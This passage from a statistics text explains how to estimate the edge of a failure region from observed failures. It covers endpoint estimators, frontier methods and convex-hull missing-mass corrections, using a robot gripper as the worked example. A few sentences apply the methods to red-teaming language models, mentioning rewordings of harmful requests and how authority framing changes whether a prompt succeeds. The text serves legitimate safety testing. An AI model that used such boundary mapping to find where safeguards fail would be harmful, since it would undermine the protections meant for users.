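Scaling by 101/100 barely helps, because it adds only 1% and the shortfall is 9%. The two-point estimator recovers half the shortfall. In this model the mean shortfall equals $\alpha$ times the mean gap between the two largest values, so adding two gaps removes the bias when $\alpha = 2$. The typical error is then 10.0%, the same as with no correction, because doubling the gap also doubles its noise. Nearly half the estimates lie beyond the true edge. A tester who wants the smallest typical error would add only one gap, even though that estimate is too low on average.

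The gripper's estimated edge depends heavily on the exponent. Adding one, two or three gaps puts the edge at 0.44, 0.55 or 0.66, and the testers cannot determine which exponent is right from four failures.

### Whether there is an edge at all

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem plays the role for maxima that the central limit theorem plays for averages. Suppose the largest of $n$ independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as $n$ grows. Apart from a further shift and rescaling, that distribution must then have the form

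$$G_\gamma(x) = \exp\!\left(-(1+\gamma x)^{-1/\gamma}\right)$$

for some number $\gamma$, the tail index. For $\gamma = 0$ the inner term becomes $e^{-x}$. The sign of the tail index separates three types of limit.

| Limit type | Tail index | Finite endpoint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | above 0 | no | Student's t distribution |
| Gumbel | 0 | usually not | normal, exponential |
| Reverse Weibull | below 0 | yes | uniform |

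A negative tail index $\gamma$ equals $-1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the edge exponent, so exponents of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to tail indices of −1, −1/2 and −1/3. *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities* (2026) describes two of the types through the value that a draw exceeds with probability $1/t$. In the Fréchet type, this value grows without limit, roughly as $t^\gamma$. In the reverse Weibull type, its distance from the endpoint shrinks roughly as $t^\gamma$. With $t = n$, this is the same $n^{-1/\alpha}$ rate at which the shortfall of the largest failing value shrinks.

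If the tail index is zero or positive, there may be no largest failing value. An object's weight or a prompt's length has no natural upper limit, and failures might become rarer as the value rises. Coordinates such as friction between 0 and 1, or a judge's score, always have a finite endpoint, but it may be the end of the scale rather than the point where the model stops failing.

A tail index close to zero is hard to tell apart from zero. The standard error of the moment estimator in this range is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of top values used, according to the variance formula in Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution*. An estimated index of −0.2 is therefore only one standard error from zero with 25 top values, and two with about 100. Even a true index of zero does not rule out an edge. *Estimation of the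 finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013) covers Gumbel-type distributions with a finite endpoint, where the points thin out faster than any power of the distance to the endpoint.

### From the top values to an endpoint

Before 1982, estimators of an endpoint used a fixed small number of top values. Hall (1982), in *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution*, improved on them by letting the number grow with the sample. More top values help because the failures just below the edge carry information about both its position and the rate of thinning. In the power model, the failing values above a threshold $u$ exceed it by $(\theta - u)/(\alpha + 1)$ on average, so

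$$\theta = u + (\alpha + 1) \times \text{average excess over } u$$

With $u = 0.07$, the gripper's other three failures have an average excess of 0.163. The estimated edge is 0.40 if $\alpha = 1$ and 0.56 if $\alpha = 2$. To use the formula, a tester has to estimate $\alpha$ from the same few values.

Dekkers and colleagues estimate the tail index and the endpoint together. Einmahl and He (2025) set out the calculation in a convenient form in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*. All the values must be positive, which a tester can ensure by adding a constant.

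1. Choose $k$ and take $X_{(k+1)}$ as the threshold, leaving $k$ values above it.
2. Take the logarithm of each of these values divided by the threshold. Let $M_1$ be the average of the $k$ logarithms and $M_2$ the average of their squares.
3. Compute $V = \dfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \dfrac{M_1^2}{M_2}\right)^{-1}$ and then the tail index, $\hat\gamma = M_1 + 1 - V$.
4. If $\hat\gamma$ is negative, estimate the endpoint as $\hat\theta = X_{(k+1)}\left(1 - \dfrac{M_1 V}{\hat\gamma}\right)$.

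The ratio $M_1^2/M_2$ measures how evenly the values lie between the threshold and the edge. As the threshold approaches the edge, the ratio tends to 3/4 for an exponent of 1, 2/3 for an exponent of 2 and 5/8 for an exponent of 3. With no finite endpoint, it tends to 1/2. These limits are close together, so a small random error in the ratio causes a large error in the estimated exponent.

This example uses 1,000 gripper failures with $\alpha = 2$ and $\theta = 0.40$, placed at evenly spaced percentiles of their distribution to remove random variation. The largest is at 0.387. With $k = 100$, the threshold is 0.273, $M_1$ is 0.139 and $M_2$ is 0.0278. These give $V = 1.66$, a tail index of −0.52 (the true value is −0.5) and an endpoint of 0.395, which is less than half as far from the true edge as the largest failure is. With only 100 failures and $k = 10$, the same procedure gives a tail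 index of −0.78 and an endpoint of 0.363, only slightly above the largest value of 0.360.

In a real sample, the estimated endpoint can fall below the largest failing value, which the true endpoint cannot do. The estimator in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* always lies above the largest value. Gruffaz and colleagues describe an estimator that also avoids estimating the tail index, since they note that tail index estimates can be unstable in small samples. It starts from the largest value and adds a weighted average of gaps between values further down the list. For 1,000 failures with an exponent of 2 and $k = 32$, it adds about 3.3% of $\theta$ on average, while the largest value falls short of $\theta$ by 2.8% on average, so the estimate is slightly too high.

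Likelihood methods choose the endpoint that makes the data most probable. When the edge is sharp, with $\alpha$ at 1 or less, that endpoint is the largest observed value itself, so the method makes no correction. Wang and colleagues multiply the likelihood by a penalty that falls to zero at the largest value, which forces the estimate beyond it. They tested this on simulated samples whose values lay, on average, a distance $\alpha$ below the edge. Each entry below gives the mean error over 1,000 samples, with the typical error in brackets.

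| $\alpha$ | Sample size | $k$ | Largest value | Penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | −0.010 (0.015) | +0.005 (0.021) |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | −0.131 (0.150) | +0.024 (0.169) |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | −0.388 (0.418) | −0.024 (0.383) |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | −0.172 (0.183) | −0.032 (0.128) |

The penalty removed much of the bias in every case. For exponents of 1 and 2, the estimates based on the 20 largest values were too high on average and had a larger typical error than the largest value alone. With an exponent of 3, both the bias and the typical error fell.

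This fits the theory: *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) cites a result that, for exponents below 2, the largest value does about as well as the moment-based endpoint estimate. Above 2, an estimate from the top $k$ values can be more accurate than the largest value alone by a factor of roughly $k^{1/2 - 1/\alpha}$, which for $k = 100$ is about 2 at an exponent of 3 and 4 at an exponent of 5. The elaborate estimators therefore help most when failures thin out quickly, which is also when the largest value is furthest from the edge.

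### Choosing how many values to use

If $k$ is small, the estimate depends on only a few values and varies a lot between samples. Increasing $k$ reduces this variation, but a large $k$ biases the estimate by including values too far from the edge for the power law to describe. Gruffaz and colleagues use $k = \sqrt{n}$ as a rule of thumb, which gives 10 values for 100 failures and about 32 for 1,000.

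A common alternative is to calculate the estimate for many values of $k$, plot the results and look for a stretch where they stay level. In one simulated sample of 1,000 with a true exponent of 2, Wang and colleagues chose $k = 63$ this way and got an estimate of 1.83. In another with a true exponent of 1, the same method gave $k = 183$ and an estimate of 0.97. Someone choosing $k$ by eye can pick the answer they prefer. *A Bootstrap-based Method to Achieve Optimality in Estimating the Extreme-value Index* (Draisma, de Haan and colleagues, 2000) replaces this judgement with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to find the $k$ that best balances bias against variance.

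To estimate the fastest possible time for the 100 metres, Einmahl and He converted 25,244 times by 5,618 male sprinters into speeds and calculated the endpoint for every $k$ from 3% to 7% of the data. The tail index was about −0.20, an edge exponent of 5, so the number of performances falls very quickly near the limit. The median estimate was 9.56 seconds, just under Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. For women, the choice of $k$ alone changed the estimate by 0.05 seconds, from 10.29 using the top 5% of the data to 10.34 using the median over all $k$.

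### How far out the edge could be

A developer who needs to avoid failures wants an upper limit on the edge more than a best guess. For uniform failures, the formula for the largest value gives one directly. The largest of $n$ failures lies below $0.05^{1/n}\,\theta$ with a probability of only 5%, so with 95% confidence

$$\theta \le \frac{X_{(1)}}{0.05^{1/n}}$$

The gripper's four failures give an upper bound of 0.33/0.473 = 0.70. Nine failures with a largest value of 0.36 would give 0.50. With 100 failures, the bound is only 3% above the largest value. The 95% means that if the testing were repeated many times, 19 out of 20 such bounds would lie above the true edge.

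Biologists face the same problem when they date extinctions, because a species usually survives past its last sighting. *Examining the Extinction of the Barbary Lion* treats the sightings as uniform draws over the time the species survived and calculates a corrected extinction date and an upper bound. *When Did Carcharocles megalodon Become Extinct?*, a study of a giant fossil shark, assumes only that the $k$ most recent finds follow the reverse Weibull form.

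The uniform bound fails badly when failures thin out. In the power model, the 95% bound for a known exponent is

$$\theta \le \frac{X_{(1)}}{1 - (1 - 0.05^{1/n})^{1/\alpha}}$$

With 100 failures, this bound is 3% above the largest value for $\alpha = 1$, 21% above it for $\alpha = 2$ and 45% above it for $\alpha = 3$. If a tester uses the bound for $\alpha = 1$ when the true exponent is 2, the bound lies above the edge only 8% of the time instead of 95%. More failures do not fix this, because the bound for the wrong exponent shrinks towards the largest value faster than the largest value approaches the edge.

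Every bound above the largest failing value depends on an assumption about the tail. Gruffaz and colleagues show that without one, methods that use only the ranks of the data fall back on the largest observed value when the permitted share of missed cases is far below $1/n$.

When the exponent is unknown, testers can base the bound on the top $k$ values. Einmahl and He's version of the theory gives the upper 95% bound

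$$\theta_U = \hat\theta\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\sqrt{k}\,\left(\hat\gamma^2/(M_1V) - \hat\gamma\right)}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{(1-\hat\gamma)^2(1-3\hat\gamma+4\hat\gamma^2)}{(1-2\hat\gamma)(1-3\hat\gamma)(1-4\hat\gamma)}$$

For the 1,000 idealised gripper failures with $k = 100$, the bound is 0.424, compared with an estimate of 0.395 and a true edge of 0.40. The formula is an approximation for large samples. It requires independent draws, a negative tail index and a $k$ small enough for the power law to hold above the threshold.

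Independent draws need not all come from the same distribution. Einmahl and He used up to five race times per sprinter, and some sprinters are much faster than others. Allowing for these differences cut the variance of their estimate by about 35%, and their 95% limit for men was 9.49 seconds. Testers who try several rewordings of each harmful request get similarly structured data, because some requests fail far more often than others.

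Standard intervals can also be unreliable when the edge is sharp. *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (2025) warns that near a tail index of −1, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, the usual conditions for likelihood methods do not fully hold and bootstrap intervals may miss their stated coverage. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that bootstrap upper limits for very high quantiles are sometimes too low. It favors profile likelihood, which keeps every value that fits the data well enough and typically gives the highest upper limit. When only a few top values are available, another option is the minimum-distance method from *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods* (Hall and Wang, 1999). It allows exact intervals and gives an answer much more often than maximum likelihood does.

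All these bounds also assume that every recorded failure is real. If a judge wrongly marked the gripper's hold at 0.94 as a drop, the largest failing value would jump from 0.33 to 0.94, and the uniform bound would rise to 1.71, far beyond the end of the friction scale. Daouia and colleagues adapt an estimator that avoids the very largest values. It compares the gaps between the values at ranks $k$, $2k$ and $4k$:

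$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\log 2}{\log\dfrac{X_{(2k)} - X_{(4k)}}{X_{(k)} - X_{(2k)}}}, \qquad \hat\theta = X_{(k)} + \frac{X_{(k)} - X_{(2k)}}{2^{1/\hat\alpha} - 1}$$

With $k = 5$, for example, the calculation does not use the four largest values. Up to four false failures beyond the edge would shift the ranks of the other values, but their distance from the edge would not affect the estimate.

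## Estimating an edge that varies with a second input

Suppose the gripper's threshold is not fixed at 0.40 but rises with mass, in a straight line from 0.30 for the lightest objects to 0.70 for objects of 1 kg. The gripper then drops an object of mass $x$ whenever the friction $y$ is below $f(x) = 0.30 + 0.40x$, and the threshold of 0.40 belongs to a mass of 0.25 kg. The failure region is the area under this line:

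$$S = \{(x,y) : 0 \le x \le 1,\; 0 \le y \le f(x)\}$$

The failure region has area $A = 0.5$. If the testers draw both mass and friction uniformly between 0 and 1, 800 tests produce about 400 failures, spread evenly below the line. The testers want to recover $f$ from these failures without knowing that it is a straight line.

Statisticians call such an edge a frontier, a term from economics, where $x$ is the labour a firm uses, $y$ is its output, and $f(x)$ is the most that any firm could produce with that labour. Firms lie on or below the frontier, just as the gripper's failures lie below its threshold, so economists have developed many of the methods a tester can use.

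### Highest failures in cells

Hardly any two test objects have exactly the same mass, so the testers cannot collect the failures at one mass and apply the one-dimensional methods. In 1964 Geffroy proposed cutting the range of $x$ into $k$ cells of equal width and taking the highest failing value in each. For the gripper, the estimated edge is then a series of flat steps, one for each band of masses.

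Girard and Jacob calculate how far these steps fall short. They treat the failures as a Poisson process with $n$ failures expected in total, which means $n/A$ per unit of area. In a cell of width $1/k$, the strip within a distance $d$ of the edge has area $d/k$ and contains $nd/(kA)$ failures on average. The highest failure lies more than $d$ below the edge only if this strip is empty, and the probability of that is

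$$P(\text{shortfall} > d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{nd}{kA}\right)$$

The mean shortfall is therefore $kA/n$. With 400 failures and an area of 0.5, it is 0.025 for 20 cells and 0.125 for 100 cells. With 100 cells, each cell has only four failures on average, and about three cells have none.

The testers don't know $A$, but they can estimate the shortfall from the cell maxima. Because the range of $x$ has length 1, the average height of the edge equals $A$. The $k$ maxima therefore add up to about $kA$ minus $k$ shortfalls:

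$$\sum \text{maxima} \approx kA - k\cdot\frac{kA}{n} = \frac{kA}{n}\,(n-k)$$

Dividing the sum of the cell maxima by $n-k$ gives $kA/n$, which Girard and Jacob add to each maximum. With 20 cells, the gripper's maxima add up to about 9.5, so the amount added is about 9.5/380 = 0.025. With 100 cells, they add up to about 37.5, and the amount added is about 37.5/300 = 0.125.

### The number of cells

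Using fewer cells reduces the shortfall, which is proportional to $k$, but each wider cell then gives a single estimate for a larger range of thresholds. With five cells, the gripper's threshold rises by 0.08 from the light side of a cell to the heavy side. The highest failure in a cell usually comes from near the heavy side and is on average 0.028 below the threshold there, which puts it 0.052 above the true threshold at the light side. An estimate from cells can therefore be too high in places, unlike the largest failing value for a single edge.

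The errors below are for 400 failures, averaged over all masses. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square error.

| Cells | Rise of the edge across one cell | Mean error | Typical error | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | +0.012 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.008 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.02 | −0.024 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.004 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The correction makes the five-cell estimate worse because it raises values that are already too high on average. It helps most with narrow cells, but even there it removes only the average shortfall. With 100 cells, each maximum depends on so few failures that the corrected steps still jump up and down by about 0.11.

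If the edge has slope $s$, half its rise across a cell is $s/(2k)$. This equals the mean shortfall when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{ns}{2A}}$$

which for the gripper is about 13. A tester does not know the slope in advance, but the formula shows that the number of cells should grow with the square root of the number of failures. Both errors then shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving them takes four times as many failures. No method can guarantee a faster rate if all the tester knows about the edge is that its slope is limited.

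### Smoothing the steps

Girard and Jacob replace the flat steps with a smooth curve by averaging neighbouring cell maxima, giving nearer cells more weight. Averaging reduces the scatter but not the shortfall, since every maximum is too low by about the same amount. Suppose the gripper's testers use 20 cells and average five neighbours with equal weights. In the middle of a cell, averaging alone reduces the typical error from 0.035 to 0.027, the correction alone reduces it to 0.026, and the two together reduce it to 0.011. These results are for a straight edge, and averaging would be less accurate near a bend because it would round the bend off.

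Near the lightest and heaviest objects, part of the averaging window lies outside the tested range, which pulls the curve down. Girard and Jacob fix this by reflecting the data at both ends of the range.

For an edge of limited slope, Girard and Jacob prove that the average error of the smoothed curve shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$ without the correction and $n^{-4/9}$ with it. At these rates, halving the error would take 5.7 times as many failures without the correction and 4.8 times as many with it, compared with four times as many for Geffroy's steps. The rates are guaranteed even for jagged edges, where smoothing helps least. They still prefer the smooth curve in practice, partly because its error follows a normal distribution in large samples, which gives confidence intervals without simulation.

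*Central limit theorems for smoothed extreme value estimates of Poisson point processes* (Girard and Menneteau, 2011) multiplies each cell's maximum by $1 + 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of failures in that cell. This is the same correction used for a single uniform edge. A cell with 20 failures and a maximum of 0.475 gives 0.475 × 21/20 ≈ 0.499. When the tests are uneven, correcting each cell separately is safer than adding the same amount everywhere. If the testers tried mostly light objects, the maxima for heavy objects would fall further short of the edge, so a uniform addition would correct the light cells too much and the heavy ones too little.

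For a plain average of $j$ neighbouring cells, the 95% confidence interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus $1.96\,kA/(n\sqrt{j})$, using an estimate of $A$. With 20 cells and five neighbours, the margin is ±0.022.

The tests may also be unevenly spread along the vertical axis, for instance if the testers ran more of them at low friction. Girard and Menneteau (2011), in *Smoothed extreme value estimators of non-uniform point processes boundaries*, stretch that axis until the points are evenly spread, estimate the edge there and convert the result back. They use the same method for star-shaped regions, in which a straight line from a central point to any other point of the region never leaves it. The angle around the centre replaces mass, and the distance from the centre replaces friction. A tester could use this to map the failures that surround a known failure.

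To stretch the axis correctly, testers have to know how the density of failures varies. They know how they distributed their tests, but not how the chance of failure declines towards the edge. If the chance of a drop falls linearly to zero at the threshold, the edge exponent within each cell is 2. With 20 failures in a cell and a threshold of 0.50, the uncorrected estimate then falls short by about 0.10 on average, and Girard and Jacob's correction adds only 0.02 to it.

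### Edges that can only rise

A tester who knows something about the shape of the edge can do without cells. If an object of 0.3 kg slips at a friction of 0.38, then an object of 0.5 kg should slip at 0.38 too. So the threshold at any mass is at least as high as the highest friction at which the gripper dropped an object of that mass or less:

$$\hat f(x) = \max\{\,y_i : x_i \le x\,\}$$

This estimate is the free disposal hull, which Deprins, Simar and Tulkens introduced in 1984 in a study of post offices. "Free disposal" is the economic assumption that a firm can always waste labour or output, so any output possible with a given amount of labour is also possible with more. Daouia, Laurent and Noh describe the hull as the lowest rising staircase that covers all the data points in *Nonparametric Boundary Regression*, the manual for a free software package for these methods.

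If the true edge never falls and every recorded failure is real, the whole area under the staircase belongs to the failure region. The staircase can therefore touch the edge but never cross it, which makes the estimate biased inward by construction. For it to fall short by more than $d$ at mass $x$, there must be no failures with a mass up to $x$ and a friction above $f(x) - d$. Under a straight edge of slope $s$, these conditions describe a triangle of area $d^2/(2s)$. The probability that it is empty is $\exp(-nd^2/(2sA))$, and the mean shortfall is

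$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi s A}{2n}}$$

For the gripper's 400 failures, this is 0.028, except at the lightest masses, where the triangle does not fit. The typical error is 0.032. Ten well-chosen cells give a smaller error, 0.021, but the staircase does not require choosing a number of cells.

In their 2010 paper, Daouia and colleagues tested the staircase estimate on 2,000 simulated samples, each with 5,000 points under a line of slope 1. At the right-hand end, the estimate was 0.0127 too low on average, close to the 0.0125 that the formula gives.

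More inputs make the staircase much less accurate. If there are $p$ inputs besides the one whose edge the tester wants, and failures don't thin out near the edge, the staircase's error shrinks as $n^{-1/(p+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of failures. Halving the error takes four times as many failures when $p = 1$ and 32 times as many when $p = 4$.

### Edges that rise and flatten

Data envelopment analysis also assumes that the edge is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as $x$ increases. The estimate is the lowest rising concave curve that covers all the failures, like a string stretched over the top of the staircase. If the true edge is concave, a straight line between two failures never leaves the failure region, so this estimate is also biased inward by construction.

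The string misses less than the staircase does. The gaps between the string and a curved edge are thin slivers that contain no failures. A sliver of width $w$ has a depth proportional to $w^2$, so its area is proportional to $w^3$. A typical empty sliver has an area of about $A/n$, so its width shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ and its depth as $n^{-2/3}$. Halving the error therefore takes only 2.8 times as many failures.

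The depth of the slivers depends on how densely the failures lie near the edge and how strongly the edge curves. *On estimation of monotone and concave frontier functions* (Gijbels, Mammen and colleagues, 1999) derives a correction that requires estimates of both the density and the second derivative of the edge. The second derivative is hard to estimate from a small sample. The string consists of straight pieces joined at corners, so its curvature can't be used for the estimate, and a tester has to fit a smoother curve first.

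### Correcting the staircase

The free disposal hull is easier to correct because, at any one mass, it is the largest value in a one-dimensional sample. For a mass of 0.5 kg, the sample consists of the frictions of all dropped objects weighing up to 0.5 kg. Its endpoint is the threshold at 0.5 kg, so the methods for a single edge apply. The frictions become sparser towards the endpoint even if the gripper's threshold is sharp, because only objects close to 0.5 kg can slip at such high friction. The edge exponent of the sample is therefore 2. It rises by 1 for each further input, and by another 1 if the probability of failure falls linearly to zero instead of abruptly.

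Bădin and Simar (2009), in *A Bias-Corrected Nonparametric Envelopment Estimator of Frontiers*, base their correction on this one-dimensional view. They report that in simulations the correction clearly reduced the hull's bias and mean squared error without extra computation.

As with a single edge, removing all of the bias can increase the typical error. In the 2010 simulations by Daouia and colleagues, a correction that used the true exponent reduced the average error at the right-hand end from 0.0127 to below 0.001 but raised the typical error from 0.014 to 0.017. When the correction had to estimate the exponent from the data, the typical error was about 0.07, even with 5,000 points. With about 300 points, the method failed completely. For one choice of the number of top values, the typical error was more than 9, for an edge at 0.25.

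### Partial frontiers

A false failure distorts the staircase more than it distorts the estimate of a single edge, because it also raises the threshold for heavier objects. Errors in the recorded coordinates also move points across the edge. Simar (2003) points out that with noisy data, both the free disposal hull and data envelopment analysis have errors about as large as the standard deviation of the noise. More tests do not remove this error.

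Partial frontiers avoid the problem by estimating a curve somewhat inside the edge. The best known is the order-$m$ frontier. Its value at mass $x$ is the highest friction among $m$ failures drawn at random from those with a mass up to $x$, averaged over all possible draws. As $m$ grows, the estimate approaches the free disposal hull.

For the gripper's heaviest objects, the friction threshold is 0.70. The staircase reaches 0.67 on average, while the order-7 frontier reaches only about 0.50. A false failure at a friction of 1.00 would raise the staircase to 1.00 for these objects. It would raise the order-7 frontier by only 0.01, because fewer than 2% of the draws of seven from 400 failures would include it.

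A curve 0.20 below the threshold is no use as an estimate of the edge without a large correction. Daouia, Florens and Simar, in *Regularization of Nonparametric Frontier Estimators*, supply one. If a single draw lands within a small distance $d$ of the edge with probability $\ell d^{\alpha}$, the order-$m$ frontier $f_m$ falls short by

$$f(x) - f_m(x) \approx \Gamma\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{1}{m\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

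To estimate $\alpha$, they calculate the frontier for three orders, $m$, $am$ and $a^2m$, where $a$ is a whole number such as 2 or 10. The frontier rises with each increase in the order, and the ratio of the two rises gives the exponent:

$$\frac{f_{am} - f_m}{f_{a^2m} - f_{am}} \approx a^{1/\alpha}$$

The size of the first rise then gives $\ell$. The recommended $m$ is about the cube root of the number of points, which gives 7 for 400 failures.

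The method was tested on 1,000 simulated samples from each of several distributions. The results below are for samples of 1,000 points, with $a = 10$ and a true edge at 1. Each entry gives the mean error, with the typical error in brackets.

| Edge exponent | Free disposal hull | Corrected order-$m$, exponent estimated | Corrected order-$m$, exponent known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.017 (0.020) | −0.004 (0.015) | −0.015 (0.020) |
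| 2 | −0.040 (0.045) | −0.010 (0.032) | −0.020 (0.028) |
| 4 | −0.131 (0.136) | −0.042 (0.117) | +0.009 (0.036) |

The corrected frontier beat or matched the hull in every row. When the exponent was 4, knowing it cut the typical error by more than two thirds, so most of the corrected frontier's error came from having to estimate the exponent. The correction is riskier with small samples. With 100 points, an exponent of 4 and $a = 2$, the corrected frontier's typical error was 0.47, almost twice the hull's 0.25.

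A test of resistance to outliers added one false point to samples of 1,000 with an exponent of 4. The false point lay at 0.80 for an input of 0.5, where the true edge was 0.50. The corrected frontier there was 0.06 too high on average, while the hull would have been 0.30 too high. But the corrected frontier's 95% confidence interval contained the true edge in only 72% of the samples, compared with 97% without the false point. An uncorrected order-$m$ frontier with $m$ equal to the number of points was 0.16 too high, and its interval never contained the edge. A partial frontier therefore resists outliers only if $m$ is small, but a small $m$ makes the correction large.

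### Shapes that suit model failures

A rising edge is a reasonable assumption when a coordinate measures difficulty, as mass does for a gripper. For a language model, the assumption holds by definition if the coordinate is the number of responses sampled from a prompt and a failure means at least one bad response, because further responses can only add failures. The assumption is much less plausible for coordinates that measure style. The maps by Munshi and colleagues had narrow bands at certain levels of authority framing, so a prompt can become less likely to succeed when it claims slightly more authority.

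Concavity is harder to justify because it depends on the scale. An edge that is concave against mass may not be concave against the logarithm of mass, whereas a rising edge still rises on any scale that keeps the values in the same order. With scored descriptors, whose steps may not be equal, a tester has no good reason to expect concavity. The free disposal hull is then safer, even though it underestimates the edge by more.

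If the shape assumption is wrong, the estimate can lie outside the failure region. Suppose the gripper's threshold rises up to 0.5 kg and then falls, perhaps because the heavier test objects have flatter sides. The staircase cannot decrease, so it counts successful holds of heavy objects as failures. The clearest sign of this error is a group of passed tests below the staircase. A single pass there may be chance if the gripper sometimes holds an object that it usually drops.

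The failures alone can also reveal the problem, because the cell maxima don't depend on the edge rising. With 400 failures and 20 cells, a cell maximum falls 0.10 or more below the true edge about 2% of the time. If the edge rises, the staircase lies on or below it, so a maximum 0.10 below the staircase is at least as rare. The probability that the maxima of three neighbouring cells all fall this far below the staircase by chance is about six in a million, so a dip in the edge is a far better explanation.

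A plot can also reveal a wrong edge exponent. Daouia, Florens and Simar applied their corrected frontier to 4,000 French post offices, with labour as input and delivered mail as output. Economists usually assume that firms are as common right at the frontier as just inside it, which means an exponent of 2. With that exponent, the corrected curve lay far from the upper border of the data. Using the estimated exponent of 3.56 moved the curve up and left only four anomalous offices above its confidence band.

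## Estimating how much of the failure region was missed

The methods for a rising edge need one coordinate, such as friction, whose limit depends on the others. Many failure regions have no such coordinate, for example when the failures form a patch with passed tests on every side. Testers can still draw the convex hull around the failures and estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next failure falls outside the hull. They estimate it by counting the hull's vertices, the failures at its corners.

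### Leaving one failure out

If we draw $n$ failures independently from the same distribution and remove one, we can construct the hull around the other $n-1$. The removed failure did not affect this hull, so it is equivalent to a new draw. The probability that it lies outside the hull is therefore the expected missing mass of $n-1$ failures. It lies outside exactly when it is a vertex of the hull around all $n$ failures.

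The same holds for every failure in the sample. Adding up the $n$ probabilities gives the expected number of vertices, $V_n$:

$$E[V_n] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{failure } i \text{ lies outside the hull of the others}) = n\,E[D_{n-1}]$$

Here $D_{n-1}$ is the missing mass of $n-1$ failures. Dividing by $n$ gives an identity that the statistician Bradley Efron published in 1965:

$$E[D_{n-1}] = \frac{E[V_n]}{n}$$

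The proof requires only independent draws from one distribution, with no two failures at the same point. It does not depend on the shape of the failure region or on the failures being evenly spread. With one coordinate and failures that start at zero, the proof gives the same average shortfall as the gaps between the gripper's failures.

When the gripper's threshold rises with mass, the hull around 400 failures has about 15 vertices on average. It therefore misses about 15/400, or 4%, of future failures if they come from the same distribution as the tests. *Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal density support* reports that, for $n$ evenly spread points in a plane, the number of vertices grows as $n^{1/3}$ if the region has a smooth edge and as $\ln n$ if it is a polygon. The missed fraction then shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$ or $(\ln n)/n$, respectively.

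Efron's identity holds on average over samples, but a tester wants to know how much of the failure region one particular set of failures missed. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that $V_n/n$ is also close to the missing mass of an individual sample. In $d$ dimensions, the mean squared difference between the two is at most $(6d+7)/n$.

### From missing mass to missing area

If the failures are evenly spread, the share of probability outside the hull equals the share of the area outside it. Dividing the hull's area by the share inside then gives an estimate of the whole region:

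$$\hat A = \frac{\text{area of the hull}}{1 - V_n/n}$$

Chatterjee and colleagues try this on 100 random points in a rectangle of area 8. The hull has 15 vertices and an area of 7.266, so the estimate is 7.266/0.85 = 8.55. The hull's area is 9% below the true area, and the corrected estimate is 7% above it. A hull around 100 random points in a rectangle has about 12 vertices on average, so this sample had about three more than average.

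Their theorem also gives a confidence interval that holds for every convex region and every sample size. For a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, it runs from $\hat A/(1+h)$ to $\hat A/(1-h)$, where

$$h = \frac{\sqrt{(6d+7)\,n}}{\sqrt{\alpha}\,(n-V_n)}$$

If $h$ is 1 or more, the interval has no upper end. For the 100 points, $d = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ give $h = 43.6/(0.224 \times 85) = 2.29$, so the guaranteed 95% interval runs from 2.60 to infinity. The lower end is also uninformative, because a convex region that contains the points must have an area of at least 7.266. In a rectangle, the upper end becomes finite at slightly more than 400 points and comes within 10% of the estimate at about 46,000. The interval is so wide because it has to cover the worst case. In the simulations by Chatterjee and colleagues, the actual errors were far below the bound.

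Baldin and Reiß (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of the volume of a convex body*, arrive at almost the same correction from a different direction. They treat the number of points as random, as Girard and Jacob do. Once the hull is fixed, the number of points inside it depends only on the hull's area and on how densely the points lie. The interior points therefore carry no information about the region outside, except through that density. If the density $\lambda$ is known, the hull's area plus $V/\lambda$ is unbiased and has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. If it is unknown, the interior points supply an estimate of it, and the result is

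$$\hat A = \frac{N+1}{N_\circ+1} \times \text{area of the hull}$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $N_\circ$ the number that are not vertices. For the rectangle, this gives 101/86 × 7.266 = 8.53.

Baldin and Reiß also show that, for a known density, the variance is the expected missing area divided by the density. Plugging in the estimates for the rectangle gives a standard error of about 0.33 and a rough 95% range of 7.9 to 9.2. This range is much more useful than the guaranteed interval, but it relies on approximations that may fail in small samples.

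For a smooth-edged region in the plane, halving the error takes 2.3 times as many points with the correction and 2.8 times as many without it. Testers who know the size of the input space could instead multiply it by the share of tests that failed, but halving the error then takes four times as many tests. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* shows the difference by estimating $\pi$ from random points in a square. The usual method counts the points inside a quarter circle, while the faster method draws a hull around those points and corrects the hull's area.

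To estimate the edge itself, Baldin and Reiß enlarge the hull until its area matches the corrected estimate. In the rectangle example, this moves every vertex 8.4% further from the centre. The enlargement spreads the correction over the whole outline, although most of the missed area lies near the rectangle's corners. The enlarged hull can therefore extend beyond the true edge along the sides and still miss the corners.

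The area correction fails when failures thin out towards the edge. The vertex count still estimates the share of future failures outside the hull, but those failures are spread over a larger share of the failure region's area, so the corrected area is too small.

### The same count for other shapes

Nothing in the leave-one-out argument is specific to convex hulls. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a general version for any rule that turns a sample into a region without regard to the order of the points. The tester removes each failure in turn, builds the region from the others, and counts how often the removed failure falls outside. That count divided by $n$ estimates the missing mass, with a mean squared error of at most

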